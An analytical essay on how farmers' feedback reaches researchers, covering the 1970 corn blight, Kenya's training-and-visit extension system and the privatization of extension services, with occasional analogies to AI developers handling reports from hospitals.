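A project can move between modes. The potato storage work was consultative when Rhoades asked farmers what troubled them and became collaborative when the team tried out racks in their compounds. It was close to collegiate by the time farmers were designing stores the engineers had never thought of. In Rwanda, the women had real power over selection, but only among the varieties breeders offered them.

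OpenAI used the consultative mode in April 2025, when it asked its expert testers for their opinion and then overrode it. Nurses at UC Davis Health had more influence, since their complaints contributed to the hospital's decision on the BioButton sensor.

The collegiate mode isn't always best. Farmers can judge a bean by growing and cooking it, but identifying a new fungus takes a laboratory.

### The corn blight of 1970

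In 1970, years after the first warnings, a leaf disease destroyed about 15 per cent of the American corn crop. A shortcut in making seed had left the corn vulnerable. To produce hybrid corn, a seed company plants two inbred lines together and has to stop the mother line from pollinating itself. Companies used to pay crews to pull off its tassels. Then breeders found a Texas corn whose cytoplasm, the material around the cell's nucleus, made the plant's pollen sterile. A mother line with this cytoplasm needed no detasselling, and a gene from the father line restored fertility in the farmer's crop.

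By 1970, at least 80 per cent of American hybrid corn had Texas cytoplasm, which carried a gene that made plants susceptible to race T, a new strain of a familiar leaf fungus. These hybrids had different names and many different parents, so they looked like a varied crop.

The farmer's usual test of comparing two hybrids fails when they share a trait like this. If both have Texas cytoplasm, both get sick, and the weather seems to be the cause. In *When the Corn Died*, Shike describes an Indiana farmer whose son worked for the seed company Pioneer and gave him enough of a new hybrid without Texas cytoplasm to plant 15 acres. The field stood out so clearly that summer that farmers drove from all over to see it. Two hospitals that buy AI tools from different firms could be misled in the same way if both tools run on the same underlying model.

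The first warnings came from the Philippines. *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001; chapter first published in 1985) describes reports from 1962 and 1965 by two plant breeders there, who had seen the fungus ravage hybrids with Texas cytoplasm as early as 1957. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) dates the discovery of the new strain in the Philippines to 1961.

American scientists looked into this. Donald Duvick of Pioneer replied in 1965 that he knew of no such difference in the United States. He suggested that Texas cytoplasm might make plants a little less vigorous, and that the Philippine environment made this worse. In 1963, A. L. Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues had tested the inbred lines that failed in the Philippines, with and without Texas cytoplasm. They found no difference because they didn't use race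 T, and they never published the result.

Hooker took the report seriously and tried to reproduce it, but he tested the right plants with the wrong fungus. An AI developer can easily make the same mistake by testing a reported failure on a newer version of the model, or without the instructions that a hospital had added. The failure doesn't appear, and the developer closes the report. Publishing Hooker's negative result would at least have let the Philippine breeders point out what was missing from his test.

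### A warning from a Wisconsin seed field

A second warning began in autumn 1967, when a seed producer near UW–Madison's Hancock research station noticed odd symptoms on his corn. The station's superintendent called Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the university, who took samples and found a fungus. This was yellow leaf blight, a different disease from the one that struck in 1970. Worf's recollections appear in UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025).

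The following spring was cool and wet, and the disease spread. When Worf walked through seed producers' fields, he saw that it had badly damaged the mother plants, which had Texas cytoplasm, and hardly touched the father plants beside them. He and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant.

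A grower's observation reached a specialist, who diagnosed the problem and tested the explanation within about a year. Worf credits the openness of some seed producers. But when he presented the findings to the trade in autumn 1968 and suggested returning to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites, the country's chief distributor of inbred seed asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf wrote this account in 2020 and places the epidemic one year after the meeting, though it came nearly two years after, so the details may not be exact.

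At least one company, Funk Brothers, changed course. According to Doyle, it noticed in 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and milder blights, and went back to an older kind of hybrid. Most of the industry carried on with the popular hybrids. Hooker's team isolated race T from an Illinois field in September 1969, but by then the seed for 1970 was already in storage. His paper warning that most of the crop was uniformly susceptible came out in August 1970, when the epidemic was well under way.

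The disease spread from Florida in February to Minnesota and Wisconsin by September. The national average yield fell from 83.9 to 71.7 bushels an acre, and farmers lost about a billion dollars, with some southern states losing more than half their corn. A group of Iowa farmers sued some 60 seed companies, alleging that the companies had known of the weakness before 1969. The state's supreme court would not let the farmers sue as a class, and some who then sued individually got little more than their court costs. Seed companies went back to detasselling, and by 1972 there was enough resistant seed for everyone.

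In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) argue that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology, rather than a terrible mistake by breeders and seed companies, as is usually thought, and that public researchers dealt with it quickly and well. There are good reasons for this view. Genes in the nucleus controlled resistance to almost every disease known at the time, so breeders had little reason to worry about cytoplasm. The National Academy of Sciences also pointed out in 1972 that neither Philippine report had warned of an epidemic, though Hooker co-wrote that study.

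Bad luck is a convincing explanation up to 1968, but less so after that, because Worf and Arny had shown in American fields that the cytoplasm alone could make corn susceptible to a disease. But Worf had proposed a change only for vulnerable sites, so even if the whole trade had agreed immediately, most of the 1970 crop might well have had Texas cytoplasm.

### Selected stories and real costs

The accounts of success in Peru and Rwanda come mostly from people who ran the projects. Researchers who consult farmers and learn nothing useful seldom publicize it. Rhoades's suppressed report is known largely because his next project succeeded and he was later interviewed about it. These cases show that users can improve a product, but they provide very little evidence of how often that happens.

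Stories of ignored warnings have the opposite bias. After the blight, people searched the literature for anyone who had predicted it, but nobody looks for the reports of diseased corn from the same years that scientists dismissed and that turned out not to matter. This makes it hard to know how alarming the Philippine papers should have seemed in 1965.

Participation can also be expensive. In 1997, the International Potato Center began running experiments through farmer field schools, in which groups of farmers studied a potato disease over a season. One trial compared three varieties under three fungicide schedules, making nine treatments, and the center's researchers later judged that such designs were sometimes too complex for training farmers. Two of the first four communities dropped out after a year. A school could cost $1,000 a season. Better disease control was worth about $236 per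 hectare a year, so a school would pay for itself if farmers applied what they had learned on a little over four hectares. But the farmers got that benefit while somebody else paid for the school. The center stopped using field schools for research after 2008.

Rwanda's method was cheaper, probably because a few experts visited a station that already existed. Hospitals could similarly lend a developer a few experienced nurses for a day instead of surveying everyone. The hospital would lose the nurses' time, though, and many of the gains would go to the developer and its other customers, so the developer would probably have to pay.

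## Why did feedback so often fail in public extension services?

The potato and bean projects depended on a few researchers who wanted to hear from farmers, but a public extension service needs a method that works with ordinary staff across a whole country. From 1975 to 1995 the World Bank promoted one such method in more than 70 countries, called the training and visit system after its regular staff training and fixed farm visits. The plan included feedback from the start. *Agricultural Extension: The Kenya Experience* (Gautam, 2000) quotes a 1984 description by Benor and Baxter in which agents visit farmers with advice and "bring farmers' problems to research".

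### A two-week timetable

Kenya tried the system in two districts in 1982 and soon extended it to about 90 per cent of its arable land. Each agent was responsible for 400 to 800 farming families in eight groups, and was to visit each group every two weeks, four groups a week. An agent could not talk to 50 or 100 families in a day, so the agent worked mainly with five to ten "contact farmers" in each group. These farmers tried out the advice on their own land and were supposed to pass it on to their neighbours, who could also come and watch.

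The agents spent a full day in training once a fortnight. A subject-matter specialist taught them the "messages" for the next two weeks, such as when to plant maize and how far apart, and took up technical problems the agents had met on farms. In the standard design, extension staff met researchers at a workshop every season. In Kenya, the specialists were to attend workshops with researchers every month.

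In theory, this was fairly quick. A Kenyan contact farmer with a sick crop waited at most two weeks for the agent, the agent waited at most two weeks for the training day, and the specialist waited about a month for the workshop. A researcher could therefore hear of the problem within two months, perhaps while the crop was still in the field. The system also gave agents better pay and transport, and freed them from other jobs that governments often give rural staff, such as collecting statistics and handling loan paperwork.

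But the same meetings had to carry advice down to farmers, and the advice took priority. Gautam found that the Kenyan projects did not even claim to involve farmers in developing the messages, and did not let them choose the topics.

### Meetings without influence

The meetings with researchers improved contact between research and extension, but according to Anderson and Feder, extension gained little influence over what researchers chose to study. A specialist could describe a problem at the workshop, but the researchers were free to continue their existing programme.

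In Kenya, even contact between extension staff and researchers was unreliable. It was weak in the early years, though good enough to supply simple messages. It broke down completely when the Kenya Agricultural Research Institute separated from the agriculture ministry, and in 1993 the two organisations signed a memorandum to restore it. When Gautam's team surveyed extension staff in 1997, most agents and specialists still said they met researchers too seldom.

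Several regional research centres received so little feedback from farmers through extension that they ran their own surveys of farmers' problems. This is some of the best evidence that the channel had failed. It also shows that researchers were not always to blame, since those at these centres wanted to know about the problems.

Gautam also reprints notes that a member of the field staff in one district wrote for a focus group. The staff member wrote that feedback was ineffective in both directions and that research rarely dealt with farmers' needs, partly because donors paid for much of it and had their own interests. The district had 14 divisions with very different needs, but research covered a single cluster.

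The lack of feedback eventually damaged the advice too. Most recommendations stayed the same for 15 years, and specialists cut back on training sessions, mainly because there was "nothing new to say". Farmers who needed advice on complicated practices, such as which fertiliser to use and how much, outnumbered those who needed it on simple ones two to one, but the advice they could use was mostly about simple practices. A working feedback channel should have exposed a mismatch that large within a few seasons.

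### Haryana, Pakistan and Kenya

The system cost about 25 to 40 per cent more than the services it replaced, mostly because it needed more staff. The evidence on whether it was worth the money is mixed. Anderson and Feder cite a study in the Indian state of Haryana that found higher yields three years after the project began. Studies of longer periods in Pakistan and Kenya found no significant effect. Perhaps the system worked only while it had something new to teach. That would fit Anderson and Feder's view that extension usually does most good when a technology is new. But the studies were done in three different places, so we can't tell whether time or place explains the different results.

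Gautam's study of Kenya is the most detailed. In 1997 interviewers visited 596 households in 12 districts, 293 of which had taken part in a 1982 survey, before the system began. A research institute at a Kenyan university ran the interviews, so that farmers wouldn't associate them with the government or the World Bank. Gautam counted a contact farmer as meeting the agent as planned if they met regularly, at least once a month, in the farmer's own field or a neighbour's. This standard was lenient, since the plan called for a visit every two weeks. Only 7 per cent of contact farmers and 2 per cent of all farmers met it. Gautam found no measurable effect of extension on farmers' efficiency or crop yields.

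The World Bank's suspension of payments in 1996 also gave the study an unplanned test, because it disrupted extension field work for almost the whole year. Sixty per cent of contact farmers and 88 per cent of other farmers noticed no change in the service. Kenya's government replied that a year was too short for farmers to notice, and that other money may have filled the gap. Gautam answered, more convincingly, that no official had mentioned any replacement funds, and that farmers who were used to a visit every fortnight would surely have noticed when the visits stopped.

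Other objections are stronger. Kenya introduced the system almost everywhere within three years, which left no comparable area without it, so before-and-after comparisons have to separate the effects of extension from those of 15 years of changes in weather, prices and much else. An earlier World Bank study, using data from 1990, estimated very high returns, but Gautam did not find them robust. Gautam also credits the projects with better-trained staff, wider coverage and, belatedly, better links with research. Extension in general has a better record than this system. Anderson and Feder cite an analysis of 289 studies of research and extension in which the median return on extension spending was 58 per cent, though they warn that poor data make such estimates uncertain.

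These evaluations mostly measured whether advice reached farmers and raised yields, and didn't measure how many of farmers' problems reached researchers. Still, an agent who doesn't visit farmers can't report their problems to researchers. Most Kenyan farmers who met an agent did so at public meetings, which are good for announcing a planting date but poor for working out why one family's beans are dying.

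### When the money ran out

Kenya's spending on extension rose from $3.92 per farming household in 1982 to $13.29 in 1996–97, after adjusting for inflation. The number of crop agents roughly doubled, from 3,328 to 6,841. By the end, staff took up about 80 per cent of running costs, and World Bank project funds paid for 90 per cent of the rest. If those figures are comparable, the government's own money for fuel, vehicles, allowances and other non-staff costs came to only about 2 per cent of running costs.

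The training and visit system could not last without the World Bank's money. Anderson and Feder report that in country after country, the Bank stopped paying, the budget fell back to its old level, and the system collapsed. The Bank had some warning. Purcell and Anderson reviewed its extension projects in *Agricultural Extension and Research* in 1997 and, according to Anderson and Feder, rated more than 70 per cent of a sample as "unlikely" or "uncertain" to be sustained.

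Feedback suffers early in a budget crisis. A government finds it hard to dismiss thousands of rural employees, so it cuts spending on their travel to farms. The service looks much the same on an organisation chart, but its agents hear less from farmers and follow up fewer problems. Swanson suggests that a service keep 35 per cent of its budget for programmes and running costs, well above what Kenya's service had left after paying its staff.

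Governments have little reason to protect money for extension. Politicians win credit for funding a new bridge or irrigation canal, but nobody can tell how much of a good harvest was due to extension. Weak support from senior officials had harmed funding and implementation in nearly half the projects in one World Bank study from the mid-1990s.

### Counting visits

Managers also had trouble judging their staff by results, because a harvest depends on rain, prices and credit as well as advice. They counted visits and training sessions instead. Kenyan supervisors checked whether agents had followed their assigned routes. An agent who spent the morning on one farmer's unfamiliar leaf disease would have fallen behind on the next visits and received no credit in the records for the work.

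Anderson and Feder point out that farmers are the only people who can easily see how good an agent's work is. But farmers had no say over the agent's pay or job. (One proposed cure was to make farmers the paying customers, through fees or privatization.)

Asking farmers for their opinion didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to be polite. In Kenya, 86 per cent of those who received advice called it useful and applicable, but only about 40 per cent had applied it. Some of the rest no doubt lacked money or land, but Gautam notes that farmers are also reluctant to volunteer criticism. In *Selective Attention and Information Loss in the Lab-to-Farm Knowledge Chain*, a study of extension in Malawi, Ragasa mentions surveys with overwhelmingly high ratings in almost every setting and warns that some farmers may be saying what they think the interviewer wants to hear.

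Extension staff were just as careful with their own superiors. Gautam's visits to farms usually involved three to five vehicles full of officials, who called on successful farmers. Most of these farmers had received so many official visits that they kept a visitors' diary. In one district, the World Bank and another donor both funded extension, and both had people in the visiting party. The local staff confided that they didn't know which programme to praise. When they learned that the Bank's visitors were evaluators and that they could speak freely, they made clear that they preferred the other donor's programme. Even then they may not have been entirely frank, because the local head of that programme was present.

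### The wrong farmers

Contact farmers were supposed to represent their neighbours, but agents tended to choose people who were easier to work with. Anderson and Feder write that agents generally preferred larger-scale, richer and more innovative farmers, who could offer them some payment in kind and were likely to get good results. These farmers also sought out agents more often, because they had more to gain from advice. In Kenya, educated farmers were significantly more likely to become contact farmers, and women were probably less likely.

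A prosperous maize grower will not report a poor neighbour's problems, because he doesn't have them. Farmers whom the Kenyan service didn't reach wanted to know about cheaper methods, marketing, and crops other than maize and coffee, but the service kept giving maize demonstrations. Poorer farmers could in theory have told a contact farmer what they needed, but only 31 per cent of farmers who weren't contact farmers themselves knew of one in their neighbourhood.

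Kenya later switched from individual contact farmers to groups, many of them women's groups. In their notes, field staff called the coverage fairer, but said the agent might arrive to find only the woman whose home was the meeting place, or a handful of members. Many groups had other purposes and did little farming together. The fixed timetable made this worse, because the agent came back whether or not anyone had a question.

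### Researchers and their rewards

Even when the farmer was well chosen and the agent conscientious, feedback depended on a researcher who had higher status than the agent and looked to other scientists for recognition. *Research Extension Linkage* (Sanusi, Ifabiyi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 20 articles, reports that researchers gain more from journal papers than from working with extension. Suppose a specialist asks a plant breeder to find out why a bean fails on the wet side of one district. The work might take two seasons and produce a result too local to publish. The specialist can't make the breeder do it, and the breeder's career may well benefit from declining.

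The two organisations also compete for money, which makes this worse. If the research institute agrees that extension workers know best what farmers need, it strengthens the extension service's case for a larger share of the budget.

Purcell and Anderson found weak links between research and extension across the World Bank's projects, and judged that neither side paid enough attention to how different kinds of farm worked. The weakness has outlasted the training and visit system. *Weak and or Non-Existent Farmer-Research-Extension Linkage Structures, a Cause for Concern* (Nyamupangedengu and Terblanché, 2016) reports a survey of 150 farmers in Zimbabwe's Nyanga district, all living within 30 kilometres of a research station. Eighty-nine per cent met extension staff every week, but 79 per cent had never met the station's researchers. The survey chose farmers from groups that met extension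 officers regularly, so the first figure probably overstates how often farmers in general saw extension staff, and it is more striking that so few of those surveyed had met a researcher.

The researchers seemed unaware of any problem. More than three-quarters of the farmers called their working relationship with the researchers very poor, while all six researchers surveyed called it good or very good. Most of the researchers were surprised to be asked about meeting farmers. They expected extension officers to tell them about farmers' problems, and they had few vehicles and little fuel for visiting farmers.

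### Six questions about a planting pit

Studies of contact show whether people meet, but not what information gets through. Ragasa's study in Malawi measured this for pit planting, in which farmers sow in rows of small pits instead of across the whole field. The method costs little except labour, so lack of money is less likely to explain why farmers ignore it. About 26 per cent of Malawi's farmers had heard of it, but only 10 per cent had adopted it.

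In 2016 and 2017 interviewers asked extension agents, lead farmers (whose role is much like that of contact farmers) and other farmers who knew of the method the same six questions. The questions covered the width and depth of the pits, the distance between them, their layout, whether to use fertiliser and which kind. Ragasa compared the answers with researchers' recommendations. Agents got an average of 4.35 right, and none got all six. Lead farmers in the same areas scored 0.56 lower on average. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of other farmers.

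*Limited Attention and Information Loss in the Lab-to-Farm Knowledge Chain* (Niu and Ragasa, 2017), an earlier version of the study, put most of the loss between agents and lead farmers. The later version adds the link between researchers and agents, which fits the scores better. Agents averaged 1.65 answers short of full marks, and lead farmers fell short of agents by about a third as much.

The study's explanation is that paying attention takes effort, so someone learning a complicated method concentrates on the details that seem important. If they wrongly decide that the width of a pit doesn't matter, they won't notice evidence that it does, even in their own field. Advice from agents improved farmers' overall scores, but of the six answers, only the one about the distance between pits improved significantly.

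All of this concerns information passing from researchers to farmers. The same could plausibly happen in the other direction, since an agent who thinks width is unimportant is unlikely to ask about it or pass on a complaint about it. But the study didn't test that, and its scoring could hide useful feedback. A farmer who made wider pits than recommended because narrow ones flooded would have lost a mark. Ragasa did check whether answers clustered by area, as they might if whole communities had adapted the method to local conditions, and found almost no sign of it. That check would not detect changes that individual farmers made for their own plots.

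Very few studies have directly measured how much farmer feedback is lost on its way to researchers. To measure this, someone would have to record the problems that farmers mention to agents over a season, then count how many reach a specialist, how many reach a researcher and how many change a trial. None of the studies in Kenya, Malawi and Zimbabwe did this. The evidence that feedback failed comes from how rarely people met, what staff said about feedback, and the Kenyan research centres that gave up waiting for it. These sources agree, but they can't show at which step the most feedback was lost.

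### Swanson's remedies

Besides joint trials on farms, Swanson proposes that researchers and specialists share a workplace. A research team might move into a district extension office, or a specialist might work at an experiment station. Permanent committees can coordinate the two organisations, provided their members are senior enough to carry out what they agree.

Swanson suggests giving farmers advisory committees at district, provincial and national level. Farmers' groups would elect the district members for two or three years, and each committee would elect someone to the committee above it. Swanson warns that the committees lose much of their value if the director of research or extension picks the members instead. The Kenyan agents who picked their own contact farmers illustrate this problem.

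These are sensible ideas, but Swanson offers no results from places that tried them, and the evidence from elsewhere is thin. In Nyanga, the station had recently started pesticide trials in two of the three areas surveyed. The share of farmers who had met the researchers was 56 per cent in one trial area, 13 per cent in the other, and zero in the area without trials. Joint trials can evidently bring researchers and farmers together, but farmers who aren't part of them may never meet a researcher. In Kenya, the research institute later led a joint programme with extension, and by 2000 Gautam reported that the link seemed to be improving and that some new technologies were emerging.

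There is a little more evidence on giving farmers power over the service. Some West African governments handed extension to farmers' associations, and Anderson and Feder report notable successes, particularly in Guinea. An agent employed by a farmers' association has good reason to listen to farmers. But the change also made links with research harder to maintain. The association had authority over its agent but not over a plant breeder in the capital. An elected advisory committee would have the same difficulty unless it had some say over the research budget.

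### A claim on engineers' time

An AI developer could easily build its own version of the seasonal workshop. Suppose a hospital appoints a nurse to collect failures of its medical scribe, and she reads out her list on a monthly call with the developer's customer team. The team passes the list to engineers whose managers judge them on the next release. Everyone has done their job, but nothing obliges an engineer to work on the list. To change that, the developer would have to reserve some engineering time for problems from the field, or let someone outside the engineering team decide that a problem must come first. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised that concerns about behaviour could block a launch. That promise matters more than another feedback form would, because it allows a problem to take priority over a release.

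The number of reports received would be a poor measure of such a system, for the same reason that the number of farm visits was. A developer could instead publish how many reports led to a product change and how long each change took. Engineers could improve these figures by fixing whatever is easiest, so the hospital should have a say in which problems count.

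## What happened to feedback when extension was privatized?

A farmer who pays for advice can stop paying when it is bad. In the 1980s this seemed likely to solve some of public extension's problems, because public agents answered to supervisors who counted visits rather than to the farmers who knew whether a visit had helped. Governments also wanted to spend less, and many began to charge farmers for extension, hand it to other organisations or sell it.

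People call all of these changes privatization, a word that Rivera and Cary consider misleading, since most governments kept some ownership, funding or oversight. The main forms give power to different people:

| Form | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User fees | Farmers pay a public agency for advice | Tasmania, from 1982 |
| Cost recovery | The agency has to earn a set share of its income | England and Wales, from 1987 |
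| Vouchers | Farmers spend government vouchers on private advisers | Chile |
| Transfer to farmers' associations | Advisers move to a body that farmers help to run and pay for | The Netherlands, from 1990 |
| Sale | A company owns the service and keeps any profit | New Zealand, in 1995 |

A farmer with a voucher can choose a different adviser but has no say in what researchers study. A farmers' association with seats on the board has some influence over the whole service. Once the service is sold, farmers can influence it only as customers.

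### The case for charging farmers

The economic argument depends on who benefits. If an adviser works out a feeding plan for one dairy herd, the herd's owner gets nearly all the benefit, and it isn't obvious why taxpayers should pay. Economists call such advice a private good. Knowledge of how a new disease spreads is closer to a public good, because one farmer can use it without leaving less for the next, and whoever produced it can't easily collect payment from everyone who gains. Markets supply too little of public goods. Much extension work falls in between, and Rivera and Cary expect the political influence of interest groups to settle how much of it the public pays for.

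Supporters of privatization expected better advice at lower public cost, and some signs were encouraging. New Zealand's advisers became more concerned with results than with activities, and took an interest in what happened to produce after it left the farm. In the Netherlands, farmers' representatives gained influence over the service as farmers paid for more of it. The change also eased a conflict within the government agency, which had been trying to look after farmers' interests while carrying out increasingly strict environmental policies. Farmers might well speak more openly to an adviser who doesn't also have to carry out those policies.

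After extension was privatized, advisers seem to have listened more closely to their remaining clients, perhaps because those clients were paying. But there were fewer clients, and less of what they said reached researchers.

### Fewer visits in Tasmania

By 1991, the Australian state of Tasmania had been charging for advice longer than anywhere else in the world. Bloome (1993), in *Privatization Lessons for U.S. Extension from New Zealand and Tasmania*, reported that 90 per cent of client farmers were contacting the service less often. They had also mostly switched from meeting advisers to telephoning them. On the telephone, an adviser hears only about symptoms the farmer has noticed, which would be little help with a problem as easy to miss as wrapped corn tassels.

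Tasmania's field staff thought that charging for conversations had cut them off from an essential source of information, and that they were losing touch with farmers' ideas and innovations. Even after ten years, the fees made up less than 5 per cent of the department's annual revenue.

The fees came on top of a reorganisation that had pushed field staff into more specialised jobs, which many were still learning. Bloome was an assistant director of the public extension service in Illinois, and wrote partly to defend public funding. But he also reported an earlier study that contradicted one of the critics' fears, that farms of one size would monopolise the staff's time.

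### From 670 staff to a sale in New Zealand

New Zealand went much further in 1985, when its Labour government told the public advisory service to fund itself entirely from user fees within five years. *Farm advisory services and consultancy*, in the national encyclopedia Te Ara, puts the service's peak at 670 staff in 56 places in 1986. Regional managers told Bloome that by 1991 the numbers of professional staff and clients had fallen by more than half, and by as much as 80 per cent in one region. They also said they knew their remaining clients in greater depth. The government sold the service in 1995 to the farm-supplies company that is now PGG Wrightson.

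Farmers could still get advice. Rivera and Cary report that the number of private farm and horticultural consultants roughly doubled, including some former public advisers. But in a 1993 conference paper that they summarise, A. B. Walker reported less interaction among organisations, less feedback from farmers to "science providers", and less information reaching poorer and less successful farmers. This is the most direct statement about feedback in any of the main cases, but it was one observer's judgement, and nobody had formally assessed the reforms.

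Charging for advice may not have been the main reason feedback declined. New Zealand's public advisers and scientists had often worked in the same office, according to John Roche, the government's chief science adviser for farming, in Farmers Weekly's *an advisory service that flows both ways*. The reforms also moved the scientists into separate Crown Research Institutes. An adviser who had once taken a diseased leaf down the corridor to a scientist now had to approach a different organisation, and would have had to even if advice had stayed free.

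The commercial service sold the government some "rural intelligence" under contract, and in principle it could have sold feedback the same way. But a buyer has to know roughly what it wants, so a ministry that can order a survey of farm incomes can't order a report on a disease it hasn't heard of.

Decades later, New Zealand's advisers still had trouble finding time for unpaid work. *Primary Industries Advisory Services System and Workforce Research* (2021) draws on interviews with 50 of them, commissioned by the Ministry for Primary Industries. One complained that a consultant's income depends on the hours in a day and the hourly rate, and that both are limited. Another said that getting paid to spend a day at a workshop with researchers would be "a fantastic thing". A third gave $195 an hour as a base rate. At that rate, an unpaid eight-hour day with researchers would cost a consultant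 $1,560 in lost fees.

The government has since rebuilt a small part of what it sold. Burke (2023) reported in *Back to the future for MPI?* that a new service, On Farm Support, would have 40 regional staff within a month, and that part of their job was to gather information for policy makers. The ministry's head wrote in Rural News (2023) that people in farming had repeatedly asked for more staff in the field. The service is free, and MPI promises in *Helping farmers and growers navigate requirements* to bring farmers' insights back into the ministry.

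Some critics objected that private advisers were already doing the job. The Farmers Weekly columnist disagreed, and blamed the lack of field staff for the sometimes ridiculous demands officials made during an outbreak of the cattle disease *Mycoplasma bovis*. By the columnist's count, the new service had 45 managers and advisers, about a fifteenth as many staff as the old one.

The new service suggests that the ministry wanted to hear from farmers again, though the ministry also had other reasons to create it, such as helping farmers with new environmental rules. The service mainly restores the link between farmers and policy makers. Roche runs both the service and the ministry's science, so farmers' problems may also reach researchers, but there seem to be no published figures on whether they do.

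### Dutch growers stop sharing

The Netherlands had more to lose from privatization than most countries. *Netwerken als levend weefsel*, a thesis by the former agriculture ministry official Wielinga, describes how the ministry ran research, extension and farm education together for decades after the war. The extension service connected farmers with researchers, industry and policy makers. The arrangement came under strain after 1984, when the ministry had to impose unpopular measures against overproduction and pollution. By the mid-1990s, policy makers had come to see knowledge as a product to trade on a market.

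In 1990 the government transferred about half of the extension service to farmers' associations. Farmers' organisations and the government had equal representation on the new board, and farmers were eventually supposed to pay half the cost. The ministry kept the staff who linked extension with research. In principle, this was close to ideal for feedback, because farmers gained power and kept their connection to researchers.

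Rivera and Cary cite a 1992 study of greenhouse vegetable growers by R. Q. Huang, which found some evidence that extension organisations no longer cooperated as they once had. Growers who used to share information in study groups had become more reluctant to do so. These groups had been an easy way to pool observations. A grower with yellowing tomatoes could learn in one evening whether others had the same problem, and so could an adviser at the meeting.

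Huang studied one sector in one district, only two years after the change. Greenhouse growers compete hard with each other, so some may have become secretive for reasons unrelated to extension. The finding is suggestive, but it can't support a general claim about Dutch farming.

### Advisers without field trials

In England and Wales, the Agricultural Development and Advisory Service (ADAS) began charging in 1987 for advice that had been free, and aimed to earn half its income from fees by 1993–94. There is more evidence about ADAS's income than about feedback. However, *Transformations of agricultural extension services in the EU* (Labarthe and Laurent, 2009) describes a vicious circle that researchers have observed in Britain and Spain. Small farms lose contact with advisers, so they don't find out what help they could ask for. They ask for less, and whoever pays for the service concludes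 that they don't need it. A developer that receives few reports from small clinics could make the same mistake and conclude that its product works well there.

Labarthe and Laurent focus mainly on what they call the back office: field trials, databases and keeping up with research. Their example is mycotoxins, poisons that fungi produce in grain. The European Union limits mycotoxins in food and also restricts fungicides, so cereal growers needed new methods. In the regions they studied in France, Germany and the Netherlands, three kinds of firm had become these growers' main advisers. Software firms followed the scientific literature but were too small to run experiments. Independent consultants ran no local trials and kept up to date by training their staff or hiring new graduates. Companies selling seed, fertiliser and pesticides did run trials, with help from the manufacturers.

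Privatization affects feedback because a report is of little use to someone who can't test it. Gayle Worf could follow up a Wisconsin seed grower's odd-looking corn because he and his colleague could plant a comparison. An independent consultant in northern France would have to find someone else to plant one. A pesticide seller could run the trial itself, but it has little reason to pay for one that might show that changing the crop rotation works better than spraying.

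Labarthe and Laurent write that the state's withdrawal weakened farmers' feedback on applied research. Joint bodies through which farmers' unions had helped plan extension in France and the Netherlands also disappeared. Labarthe, Gallouj and Laurent (2012), in *Privatization of advisory services and the quality of evidence for farmers?*, interviewed managers at 16 advisory firms in the same three countries. They concluded that farmers may get weaker evidence because advisers' expertise replaces controlled trials.

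Australia also moved toward private extension. Marsh and Pannell (2000), in *The New Environment for Agriculture*, found that private firms were doing a large proportion of the work. Pannell Discussions' *Agricultural extension in 10 years* (2013) predicted that governments would not reverse their cuts, because they had dismantled too much to rebuild without major new investment. If that is right, a government that privatizes extension as an experiment may find it very hard to restore the public service.

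### Who pays for a shared answer?

Suppose a new leaf disease costs each of 300 farms $200 a year, and finding the cause would take $6,000 of adviser and laboratory time. Together the farms lose $60,000 a year, so the work is well worth doing. But no farmer will spend $6,000 to save $200 a year. Even a farmer with a larger loss would do better to wait for a neighbour to pay, since the answer will soon spread. A consultant can't make money by selling the answer either, because the second client will probably have heard it from the first.

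Public extension agents picked up much of the necessary information while giving advice. An agent visiting farms to talk about fertiliser, for example, might see the same leaf spots at six of them. When fees reduced the number of visits, advisers also noticed fewer problems, although nobody had decided to spend less on feedback.

Hourly fees especially discourage farmers from reporting minor observations. Most odd-looking leaves turn out to be nothing, and a farmer can't tell in advance which ones matter. Mentioning a leaf to a free agent takes a minute, but with a paid consultant, the farmer pays to hand over information that will mostly help other people, if it helps anyone. Researchers have the same difficulty, because working out a new method takes many small exchanges whose value nobody knows beforehand. Most of these exchanges won't happen if someone has to pay for each one.

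Secrecy is a separate problem. A consultant who discovers a remedy can charge for it only while rivals don't have it, and a grower with an unusually good crop may prefer that the neighbours not know why. Rivera and Cary point out that manufacturers have long treated information this way, using patents, licences and paid consultants, and that commercial farming was becoming more like manufacturing. Sharing the cost of research among all farmers prevents free-riding, but it doesn't prevent secrecy unless whoever pays also insists on publishing the results.

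### How much did privatization really change?

Nobody seems to have counted farmers' observations before and after a reform. The direct evidence consists of Walker's judgement, the impressions of Tasmanian staff, a study of greenhouse growers and interviews with advisory firms. Public employees who have just had to start charging their clients are unlikely to be neutral about it. Ritchie (1997), a former manager of New Zealand's privatized service, also had an interest in the matter. *From the Public to the Private Sector* describes the service favourably and says its overall mission of leading agriculture and horticulture had stayed the same.

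Most quantitative studies have not looked at feedback. Labarthe and Laurent observe that economists tend to compare how efficient public and private advice is for individual farms, and ignore the back office. In a later version of their argument, *Privatization of agricultural extension services in the EU* (2013), they still wrote that the effect on small farms "should be better assessed".

Some of the best data suggest that fees aren't why small farms get less advice. Labarthe and Laurent studied cereal and field-crop farms in France's Rhône-Alpes region, where officials had added questions about advice to the 2000 farm census. None of the 701 smallest farms had been in touch at least three times in a year with an adviser from a development organisation, usually a chamber of agriculture, compared with 69 of the 271 largest, or about a quarter. This advice was free or nearly free, so its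 price can't explain the gap. Mangheni, in *Transitioning from public to private sector agricultural extension*, cites a similar result from Pakistan. A pesticide company's advisers worked with large landholders, but government agents also favoured farmers with more land and education than average.

Kenya's public extension service passed so little feedback to researchers that privatizing it would have made almost no difference to what they heard. New Zealand and the Netherlands had more feedback to lose because they had working connections between farmers, advisers and scientists. Feedback to researchers quite likely weakened in both countries, but the evidence doesn't show by how much, or how much of any decline was due to fees rather than the reorganization of research.

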